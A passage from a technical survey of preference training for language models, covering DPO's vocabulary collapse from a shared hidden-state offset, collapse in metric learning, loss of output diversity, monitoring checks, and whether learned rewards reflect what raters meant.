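Only the first term depends on the rater's choice. The second is lowest at $m=0$, so it keeps the policy near the reference. Since the second term needs no label, training could compute it over all possible responses, whose probabilities can't all fall at once. Guo and colleagues approximate this by treating everything outside the labelled data as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the probabilities of the labelled responses. For long texts, that probability is almost exactly 1 under both the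 policy and the reference, so the hyper response has an implicit reward close to zero. Comparing a labelled response with the hyper response therefore penalizes a fall in the labelled response's own probability. Guo and colleagues report results as good as DPO's or better.

### A shared offset in the hidden states

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, traced a common shift from the hidden states of a language model to the breakdown of its text. Let $h_t$ be the final hidden state at position $t$ of a response, and $h_t^{\text{base}}$ the same state before preference training. They split the change into two parts:

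$$h_t - h_t^{\text{base}} = \bar b + r_t.$$

The "common-mode offset" $\bar b$ is the average change over all positions in a set of rejected responses, usually 80, and $r_t$ is what remains of the change at each position after subtracting $\bar b$. The measurement needs only two checkpoints.

The offset had nearly the same direction across responses. In six runs, the offsets of individual responses had a median cosine above 0.97 with their overall mean, and the offsets of preferred and rejected responses had cosines of 0.83 to 0.996 with each other. *MetaSteer* (2026) likewise describes DPO as adding a roughly fixed direction to the final hidden state, but cautions that the formula for a single pair of tokens doesn't imply a common direction across examples.

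A shared shift of the hidden states doesn't cancel exactly from the margin, because its effect on a token's probability depends on the context. For a small shift $\delta$, the margin changes by about $\langle g_w - g_l,\, \delta\rangle$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the average gradients of the two scores with respect to the hidden states. The margin therefore constrains $\delta$ along only one of thousands of directions. In a Llama 2 run on UltraFeedback, adding the trained offset to the original model lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 14.5 nats per token and that of the rejected ones by 15.2, so the margin moved by only 0.7. A nat is one unit of natural log-probability, so a drop of 15 nats divides a token's probability by about three million.

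The output layer $W$ converts the offset into extra logits, $W\bar b$, which are the same at every position. If one token gains much more than the rest, it eventually becomes more likely than the token the base model would have written. Li and colleagues define the dose as the token's gain divided by its initial gap to the top token. If a token starts 17.5 nats behind, a gain of 10 gives a dose of 0.57, which is too small to close the gap, while a gain of 20 gives a dose of 1.14 and makes it the top token. In 510 training snapshots, no token with a median dose below 1 was the top token at more than half of positions. A dose above 1 did not always cause collapse, since Llama 3.2 3B reached 2.75 and still wrote fairly fluently.

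This differs from the squeezing effect, which moves probability to tokens that the model already favours. Here, the tokens the model collapsed onto typically started 17 to 39 nats behind. Many were rare fragments, such as "textt", with unusually long vectors in the output layer, but Llama 2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf" on UltraFeedback.

Four interventions support a causal role for the offset:

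- Adding $\bar b$ alone to the base model's hidden states put the eventual winner on top at nearly every position in the rejected responses. Adding $r_t$ alone rarely did.
- Subtracting the offset from the hidden states of rejected responses before scoring them, so that its growth no longer widened the margin, prevented collapse in the main Llama 2 run.
- Injecting the offset into an untrained copy made the token dominate on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length did not.
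- Subtracting half of $W\bar b$ from the logits of a collapsed model cut the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts, though the model still didn't use the required answer format.

### Collapse across 17 base models

The main experiments use a harsher objective than DPO. The model learns to rank four responses to a driving situation by the severity of their physical consequences. Each response's score is its average log-probability per token. The objective has no reference policy, and $\beta$ is usually 0.12. With two responses instead of four, the objective would be SimPO without its target margin.

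After 504 training steps on 5,383 such lists, Llama 2 7B picked the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists. Yet 96% of its samples were degenerate, and the token "textt" gained 89% of the probability lost by other tokens.

Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from five tokenizer families. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original number of steps. Twelve of these settled on one token, while Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Of the other three, Llama 3.2 3B did not collapse within six times the original steps, but Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 2B were trained for only three times the original steps, so they might have collapsed later. Li and colleagues also used the accumulated learning rate of earlier runs to predict that full fine-tuning of Llama 2 would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and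 it collapsed at step 250.

The pressure depends on the loss. Li and colleagues define a loss's "demand" as the gap per token at which its push falls to about 1% of its initial strength. The demand is about $5/\beta$ for a score averaged over tokens and $5/(\beta|y|)$ for DPO's summed score. The table shows runs on UltraFeedback. Its last column gives how often a separate reward model preferred a run's output to its starting model's.

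| Loss and starting model | Passes over the data | Demand (nats per token) | Offset length | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama 2 7B | 3 | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference policy | 9 | 42 | 91 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B | 3 | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning | 9 | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
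| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 3 | 3.0 | 33 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 9 | 3.0 | 77 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 3 | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 9 | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO at its usual setting also developed an offset but stayed far from collapse. Li and colleagues attribute this to its low demand rather than its reference policy, because adding a reference to the per-token loss didn't help. Low demand can't be the whole explanation, because the dose never passed 1 even when they lowered DPO's $\beta$ as far as 0.0003, which by their formula raises the demand to about 92 nats.

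SimPO's 7% win rate in the third row comes from a different kind of damage. Its samples became strings of unrelated words, which pass the usual test for degenerate text because they don't repeat. An offset's length is also a poor warning sign by itself. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the driving data produced an offset of length 56, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4.

### Ranking accuracy and an outside judge

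In 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback (not the 17 base models above), the models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to write worse responses, as judged by two reward models. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and win rate over the base model was −0.78 with one judge and −0.79 with the other. Each comparison used one sample for each of 300 prompts.

The correlation comes largely from a difference between two groups of runs. The six runs that used DPO, a supervised loss or strong supervised regularization had ranking accuracies of 63% to 66% and won 52% to 68% of comparisons. The other eleven, mostly SimPO and per-token ranking, had accuracies of 67% to 76% and won 6% to 26%. Within those eleven, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.3. Ranking accuracy therefore can't be used to choose between losses, though the result doesn't show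 that each extra point of accuracy makes a model worse.

The margin is no better as a signal for when to stop training, because one token began to take over at margins of 13 to 27 nats in Olmo 3 but 44 to 59 nats in OLMo 2.

### Penalizing the offset

The remedy from Li and colleagues keeps the subtraction from the second intervention and adds one or both of these penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}}\,\lVert\bar b\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\text{loud}}\;\kappa\log\sum_v e^{(W\bar b)_v/\kappa}.$$

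The first keeps the offset short. The second is a smooth version of the largest logit gain, with $\kappa$ setting the smoothness, so it allows a long offset if no single token has a large logit gain. On the driving data, the full recipe also includes a supervised loss on the best response.

None of the four base models trained this way collapsed, including the three trained for three times the original number of steps. No token received more than 20% of the lost probability, and pairwise ranking accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%. On Llama 2, a single token received 71% to 81% of the lost probability when training used the supervised loss alone, DPO-Positive or another regularizer.

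At six times the original length, the penalties no longer contained the problem in the OLMo models. Probability moved to punctuation, early endings or families of related words, and the position-specific part $r_t$ became the main cause. Penalizing $r_t$ as well fixed Olmo 3 but not OLMo 2. Li and colleagues ran most settings with a single random seed and tuned the penalty strengths on the driving data. On UltraFeedback the recipe won 65% of comparisons with the base model, but a supervised loss alone won 64%, so although the penalties prevent one kind of breakdown, they do not clearly improve the text.

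### Three kinds of collapse in metric learning

Metric learning researchers met collapse earlier and distinguish three forms of it.

In the most complete form of collapse, the model maps every item to the same point. *FaceNet* reported this when training always used the hardest negatives, the photographs of other people that the network placed closest to the anchor. Its remedy was to use "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the target margin. Wu and colleagues point to noise as one cause. Training pushes a negative away from the anchor along the difference between their embeddings, and when the two embeddings nearly coincide, noise determines the direction.

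Hard negatives don't always cause collapse. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) contrasts FaceNet, which used batches of thousands, with later work in which the hardest negatives worked best in batches of 72. The hardest of several thousand candidates is likely to be much closer to the anchor than the hardest of 72, and is more likely to be mislabeled.

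Each class can also shrink to a point while the classes stay apart. Levi, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* that the contrastive loss is lowest when this happens, because it penalizes any distance between two items of the same class. The triplet loss doesn't require this, because it reaches zero once every positive is closer than every negative by the margin. But when some labels are randomly wrong, no arrangement gives zero loss, and they prove that every optimal arrangement shrinks each class to a point.

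In one experiment, researchers trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using only the digits 0 to 5, then checked how often an image's nearest neighbour showed the same digit. Pulling each image only towards the nearest one with the same even or odd label raised that rate from 42.0% to 65.8% on those digits and from 35.2% to 42.3% on the unseen digits 6 to 9. On photographs of birds, the same change raised the score of a network trained with a triplet loss only from 61.5% to 61.8%.

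In dimensional collapse, the embeddings stay apart but occupy only some of the available directions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) detected it by computing the singular values of the covariance matrix of 128-dimensional embeddings and finding several close to zero. The networks were trained to match altered copies of the same image, and the collapse had two causes. If the alterations vary more along some direction than different images do, training shrinks that direction. In networks with several layers, each singular value of the weights also grows in proportion to its own size, so the small ones grow more slowly even without strong alterations. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) identifies a third cause, a large learning rate. In its simulations, a rate of 1 left the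 embeddings on a single line.

### Measuring spread and greediness

Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, measured how tightly each loss packs a class. With $C$ classes, $N_c$ items $z_i$ in class $c$ and class average $\mu_c$, the within-class variance is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert z_i-\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

Zeng also measured "greediness", the tendency to keep training on examples that already satisfy the loss. The active ratio is the share of a batch's pairs or triplets that have nonzero loss, and the gradient norm is the average size of an update.

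| Measure | Contrastive loss | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variance, synthetic data | 0.031 | 0.074 |
| Within-class variance, handwritten digits | 0.0030 | 0.0059 |
| Active ratio | 65% | 38% |
| Gradient norm | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Epochs to cut the loss by 90% | 27 | 43 |

The contrastive loss made many small updates and packed classes tightly, while the triplet loss made fewer, larger updates. The gap in active ratio is partly due to how the losses are defined. Half of the sampled pairs were positive, and the contrastive loss on a positive pair is zero only when the distance is exactly zero, so its active ratio could hardly fall below 50%.

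*Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven losses on five image datasets and draws the same contrast, but its figures only partly support it. On CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects, the mean within-class spread was 0.066 for the contrastive loss and 0.144 for the triplet loss. On the two fine-grained datasets, the contrastive loss had the larger spread, at 0.401 against 0.386 for car models and 0.387 against 0.357 for bird species. It also retrieved the right bird more often, 51.4% of the time against 46.4%, and no loss was best on every dataset. The active ratios and gradient norms are the same as in the 2025 paper despite a different network and batch size, so it's safer not to count them as a second measurement.

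### What carries over to preference training

Complete collapse is possible in metric learning because putting all the embeddings in one place satisfies every term that pulls embeddings together. DPO can't collapse the compared responses this way because they stay fixed while the policy changes. The result from Levi and colleagues doesn't apply to DPO either, since good responses don't form a class whose members should be close together. Wrong labels have a useful side effect in DPO because the disagreement they create keeps the optimal margin finite.

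When all embeddings coincide in triplet training, every triplet has a loss equal to the target margin, so a training curve stuck at that value is a warning of collapse. The preference loss does not show vocabulary collapse this way, because it is low and still falling when the collapse happens.

The concept of greediness carries over to DPO, but the active ratio is not a useful measure of it there, because DPO's weight never reaches zero and the ratio is always 100%. The demand in *ECHO* is a more useful measure of how long a loss keeps updating the model. One could also count the pairs whose weight is still above 1%.

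Hidden states move during DPO, so the singular values that Jing and colleagues used can reveal lost dimensions in a language model. But those values come from a covariance matrix, which measures spread around the average. Adding the same offset to every hidden state leaves the matrix unchanged, so this test would miss the common shift, and the average has to be measured separately.

Methods like FestDPO compare images through an encoder, and freezing that encoder prevents the metric-learning kind of collapse. Training the encoder along with the generator would make this collapse possible again. In either case, the generator's samples can still become too alike.

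### Loss of variety in the outputs

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after each stage of training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and averaged the cosine distance between sentence embeddings. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
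|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO reduced diversity much more in the Instruct model than in the Think model, probably because the Think model had little diversity left. A small drop during DPO can therefore mean that diversity was lost earlier in training. On some mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

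Counting distinct words would have missed most of this narrowing. In the Think model's stories, the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some narrowing is welcome, because a better model makes fewer different mistakes. To separate this from unwanted narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. About 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

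A diversity score needs a target, because more variety isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the data they should match. For image generators, Wang and colleagues tracked the LPIPS distance between images made from the same prompt and the variance of features from the DINO vision network. Both stayed higher with their method, APO, than with standard DPO, and the gap widened during training.

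### What to monitor

Each measurement below should use the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint, starting before DPO. In *ECHO*, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight largest entries of $W\bar b$ beforehand in seven of nine base models, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this only after the runs had finished, so nobody has yet shown that acting on it would save a run. Only the dose has an established threshold, which is 1. For the other measurements, the best guide to what is normal is a healthy run of the same model.

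| What to record | Reading | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, plotted separately | Preferred rises, rejected falls | The margin is growing as intended |
| | Both fall slowly | Likelihood displacement, which may be harmless; read samples to find out what replaced the preferred response |
| | Both fall by several nats per token | A large common shift; check the offset |
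| Diversity of about 16 outputs per prompt, in meaning as well as wording | Meaning narrows, wording stays varied | The model is rephrasing one answer |
| | Diversity falls overall but not among correct answers | The model is making fewer mistakes |
| | Diversity holds, but the starting model finds the samples very improbable | Possible incoherent text, as in the SimPO runs |
| Hidden-state offset $\bar b$ and the largest entries of $W\bar b$ | Long offset, no token stands out | Common after fine-tuning; not an alarm by itself |
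| | One token's gain keeps growing | Early warning of vocabulary collapse |
| | Dose above 1 | Collapse is possible; stop and inspect samples |
| Win rate of new samples over the starting model's, from a judge that did not label the training data | Rises along with ranking accuracy | The preferences are improving the outputs |
| | Falls while ranking accuracy rises | The model is getting better at ranking and worse at writing; go back to an earlier checkpoint |

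## Testing whether the learned scores still match what raters meant

A model can avoid collapse and still learn something other than what its raters wanted, partly because the preference data leaves out some of what they meant. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate and more polite of two answers about a drug dose. The dataset records the choice, but not which difference decided it, how much that difference mattered, or whether another rater would have agreed. DPO fills these gaps with assumptions. The policy likelihood determines which other outputs gain probability along with the preferred one, and the Bradley–Terry model treats agreement among raters as strength of preference.

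### Agreement is not importance

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that learns only from choices between responses can always find the model a developer would like best. In their example, model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has better style on two others, so B wins two of the three comparisons. If the medical fix is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A is far better, but a record of wins doesn't include those values.

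Training makes such tradeoffs anyway. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. The data contained no information about which examples could acceptably get worse.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often raters agree. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so both pairs get an agreement rate near 100% and a similar gap in reward. Agreement shows how easy it is to see which response is better, not how much the difference matters.

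Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay for each improvement across more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers reported taking 6–10% longer per pair as a result. Training then used a squared loss to pull each margin toward the stated payment, much as other methods use target margins taken from strength ratings. On held-out pairs, the squared error between margins and payments was 56% lower than with DPO. This comparison favors the new method, which is trained to minimize that same error. The scale of DPO's margins also depends on $\beta$ and the length of training, so part of the gap may come from a difference in units.

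### Raters who disagree

Some disagreement is just error, and Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work suggesting that over 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are noisy. They study DPO, IPO and SLiC when labels flip at random. With enough data, the implicit reward can rank answers to new prompts almost perfectly even when nearly half the labels are wrong, provided the prompts form two well-separated clusters that call for opposite answers. Closer clusters need many more samples. The proof covers a limited number of training steps and assumes the same two one-token answers for every prompt.

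Random errors average out with more data, but real differences in taste don't. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward puts responses in order of their Borda count. This is the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

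When all raters share one reward function, the Borda count gives the same order as that reward. When they don't, it can give a different order from the average reward. In an example about summaries, one third of raters love long ones, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The first four rows give the rewards from that example. The win rates follow from them if each rater obeys the Bradley–Terry model and all three lengths are equally common:

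| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for raters who love long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for raters who love short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for raters who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO would make medium summaries about 14% more likely than short ones. The policy that maximizes average reward under the same KL penalty would make them 28 times less likely. The pooled choices here fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so checking the fit on anonymous data would not reveal the problem.

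The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, although no rater's preferences change. A misspecified policy has a similar dependence on the data, but this reversal occurs even if the policy can represent any distribution.

Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with no political leaning. The answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in how often each alternative appeared put a different answer on top. They calculated this from survey responses, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a trained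 model.

No algorithm can recover the average reward from anonymous choices. Knowing that the same person made two comparisons allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of rater labels every pair, there is a loss that finds the right policy in the limit, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no such direct loss can use the other pairs. Using all the data requires separate reward models for different raters.

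Another option is distributional preference learning, which gives each output a distribution of scores instead of a single number. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the method's central idea as treating disagreement as part of what the model should learn. The survey also notes that maximizing the average can conflict with protecting minorities, so a developer must decide whether the average is the right goal. Either way, a dataset should record which rater made each choice.

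### The choice of distance can reverse a ranking

Methods that replace the likelihood with a distance add another assumption. Suppose the model's output is at $(0,0)$ and raters compare responses at $(3,0)$ and $(2,2)$:

| Distance from $(0,0)$ | To $(3,0)$ | To $(2,2)$ | Nearer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3 | 2.83 | $(2,2)$ |
| L1 | 3 | 4 | $(3,0)$ |

Euclidean distance gives one large difference more weight, relative to several moderate ones, than L1 distance does. This could determine whether a picture with one badly drawn hand counts as nearer than a picture whose colours are slightly off everywhere.

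The reversal carries over to DPO's scores. Suppose the reference output is $(3.5, 1.5)$, which is equally far from both responses under either distance, and $\beta = 1$. If raters preferred $(3,0)$, a model that now produces $(0,0)$ ranks the pair wrongly under Euclidean distance, with a margin of −0.17, and correctly under L1, with a margin of +1. The raters' choice doesn't show which distance they had in mind, if any.

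### Ideal-point models

In an ideal-point model, distance is itself the theory of how people choose. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that each person has an ideal point $a$ in a space of features and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, write the chance that the person prefers $y$ to $y'$ as

$$h\big(\lVert y'-a\rVert^2 - \lVert y-a\rVert^2\big),$$

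where $h$ is an increasing function that equals ½ at zero. If $h$ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $-\lVert y-a\rVert^2$, which peaks at the ideal point.

In DPO with squared distances, the generator's output $\mu$ takes the place of the ideal point, but the reference cancels the $\lVert y\rVert^2$ terms and leaves the linear reward that couldn't represent a taste for medium brightness. Suppose raters prefer a brightness of 1 to both 0 and 2, and the data contain equal numbers of each pair. With an ideal point $a$, the margins are $2a-1$ and $3-2a$, and the loss is lowest at $a=1$, the brightness raters prefer. With $\beta=1$, the DPO margins are $2(\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}})$ and $-2(\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}})$. Raising one lowers the other by the same amount, so the output stays at the reference, wherever that is. Dropping the reference would let the reward peak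 at medium brightness again, but would break DPO's connection to RLHF.

An ideal-point model still needs the right distance measure. Truong's *Human Preference Models* lists having to choose one as a drawback and notes that people usually pick Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance gives every feature equal weight and doesn't let features interact. But a shopper may want one material in a $50 shoe and a different one in a $200 shoe. Xu and Davenport (2020) give this example in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, where they learn the ideal point together with a Mahalanobis metric, whose matrix $M$ can weight each feature and each interaction separately.

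Small changes in $M$ can reverse a ranking. In the example with $(3,0)$ and $(2,2)$, increasing the weight of the second coordinate's squared difference from 1 to above 1.25 reverses the Euclidean ranking. Comparisons can't determine the overall scale of $M$, but the scale doesn't affect the ranking. They also can't locate the ideal point along a direction that $M$ ignores, but this does little harm because that direction doesn't affect the person's choices.

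PAL extends the idea to raters who disagree. It learns a transformation of a pretrained model's representations, because Chen and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that distances between the original representations match human judgement. Each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, so a new rater has to make only enough comparisons to estimate the weights. Chen and colleagues also warn that collecting datasets under rigid rubrics removes much of the disagreement that a method like this could learn from.

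### When wording and preference disagree

Several DPO variants measure the distance between texts with a general-purpose encoder. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested how well such distances track preferences. They used 11 datasets from online deliberations and opinion surveys, in which 1,462 people wrote their own views and rated other statements. Each triplet contained a person's own text and two statements that person had rated, and an encoder was correct if it placed the higher-rated statement closer to the person's text.

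The best off-the-shelf encoder was correct 65.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Statements in the nearest fifth also had approval rates 15 to 20 percentage points higher than those in the farthest fifth. But people who share an opinion often share vocabulary, so the encoder could have been matching words.

To separate opinion from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' statements to make 875 hard triplets. Each triplet contains a statement, a paraphrase that keeps its opinion, and a near-copy that reverses it. For one statement, which said that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics, the best encoder gave the near-copy a similarity of 0.87 and the paraphrase 0.82.

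They then fine-tuned each encoder on synthetic triplets of this kind, built from other topics:

| Encoder | Natural triplets, before → after | Hard triplets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% → 68.6% | 48.3% → 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% → 63.0% | 26.7% → 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% → 61.1% | 6.3% → 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% → 58.6% | 8.2% → 27.4% |

Two of the encoders had chosen the reversed opinion more than 90% of the time. The proposed explanation is that cosine similarity adds a part reflecting opinion and a part reflecting wording and style, with equal weight. The two parts usually agree on natural data, which hides the problem. Training on triplets in which they conflict makes the encoder give wording less weight. When wording and opinion agreed in the training triplets, accuracy on hard triplets rose only to 59.3% for sentence-T5-XL.

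The same prompt produced the hard triplets for training and testing, so the natural data are better evidence of a general improvement. Accuracy on the natural data improved modestly, rising for 52% of participants and falling for 31%.

Training on votes from the topic itself helped more. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used each topic's votes to fit a linear map from its embeddings to a 20-dimensional space, where squared distance predicts preference. This is an ideal-point model in which each person's own statement is the ideal point. It reached 77.6% accuracy on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, and it needed only about 50 labelled triplets per topic to beat the fine-tuned encoder. Replacing the distance with an inner product left accuracy on natural triplets about the same but lowered it to 73.3% on hard ones. The inner product omits the squared length of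 the rated statement's vector, and the reference model cancels the same kind of term in DPO's squared-distance margin.

These participants judged whether they agreed with opinions, so the percentages don't apply to raters who judge the quality of answers, but the confusion between wording and meaning probably does. For example, SA-DPO scales its target margin by cosine distance. If two statements had opposite meanings but a similarity of 0.87, it would set a target of only 0.44, below its average of 0.7.

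### DPO's scores as judges

Because DPO gives every response an implicit reward, a trained policy can also act as a reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares this implicit reward model with an explicit one, which applies a linear function to the network's final hidden state. Both used the same starting model, data and loss.

In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement to four that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so training had lowered the scores of paraphrases of the preferred responses relative to paraphrases of the rejected ones.

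The training step shows how this can happen. For an explicit reward model with fixed hidden states, one step changes the score of a new response with hidden state $h$ in proportion to

$$\langle h,\; h_w-h_l\rangle,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. Paraphrases usually have similar hidden states, so they gain or lose together. The update to the implicit reward uses the weighted inner products behind the CHES score, and the weights depend on the exact tokens. A weight is positive when two tokens are identical, but it can be negative when they are different words that would fit in the same place. Raising the probability of one word in a context takes probability from its synonyms.

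Razin and colleagues also study one-token responses with fixed hidden states, where each comparison changes only the output vectors of its two tokens. They prove that two tokens that never appear in training keep equal implicit rewards, so the model's accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden states have the right structure.

DPO can generalize well to new prompts and still fail on new wordings. Im and Li's optimistic result about noisy labels is consistent with this, because their proof uses the same two tokens in training and testing.

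In more realistic tests, six models with one to eight billion parameters gave these average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
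| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. After training on chat, it was ten points better on mathematics and code, which the token-level account doesn't explain.

Other researchers had suggested that implicit rewards are weaker because the policy must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, although the policy couldn't generate any valid routes. Removing the reference policy didn't close the gap between the two kinds of reward model.

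### Rankings that training rarely corrects

The margin counts only changes from the reference, so it can be positive even when the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Ranking accuracy measures how often the preferred response actually has the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most preference-tuned models have a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. One DPO-trained model, Zephyr 7B, reached 42% when responses were compared by total probability and 54% when they were compared by length-averaged probability. A policy that minimized the DPO loss perfectly, using the true proportions of raters who preferred each response, would typically reach 98% or 99%.

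The main obstacle is the reference policy. If it gives the rejected response $e^c$ times the probability of the preferred one, DPO has corrected the ranking only when the loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313. With $c = 50$, a gap that long responses can easily have, it has to fall to 0.007. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening margins on pairs already in the right order.

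Low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model writes badly, because the model may produce neither of the responses being ranked. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Similarly, better rankings went with worse writing in the *ECHO* experiments.

### The defence from choice theory

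These results might suggest that DPO's basis in the Bradley–Terry model is simply wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, argue that DPO doesn't need that model. They start from broader axioms about how people choose and derive

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x) = F\big(u(x,y)-u(x,y')\big),$$

where $u$ is a utility and $F$ is any strictly increasing function with $F(z)+F(-z)\le 1$. If the sum is below 1, the remainder is the chance that a rater declines to choose. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which $F$ is logistic.

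The extra freedom makes it possible to fit preferences that the Bradley–Terry model cannot. In the earlier example, raters preferred A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, so Bradley–Terry required 84% for A over C. If the true figure is 80%, another $F$ fits all three pairs. Zhou and colleagues also prove that any loss meeting their conditions is compatible with any choice model in the framework, and they extend the framework to target margins and length corrections. A developer can therefore change DPO's loss without first finding a new theory of human choice to justify it.

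But the framework still assumes a single utility. No $F$ fits the 70% that the example originally had for A over C, because the utility gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. The pooled choices about summary length do satisfy the framework, yet the resulting utility still favours the summaries with the lowest average reward. Because many losses are compatible with many choice models, developers also can't use the theory to determine which loss recovers what raters meant, and need tests on people to find out.

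### A test procedure

The following procedure combines checks from these studies and needs a few hundred prompts held out from training. With 400 pairs, a measured accuracy near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 percentage points.

1. **Ask fresh raters about the model's own outputs.** Sample two responses per prompt from the trained model and show them to at least three people who didn't label the training data. Measure how often the implicit reward agrees with the majority, and do the same for held-out pairs from the original dataset. Raters' agreement with each other limits what to expect. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs, and each picks the more popular response equally often on every pair, even a perfect score would match a single rater only about 85% of the time.

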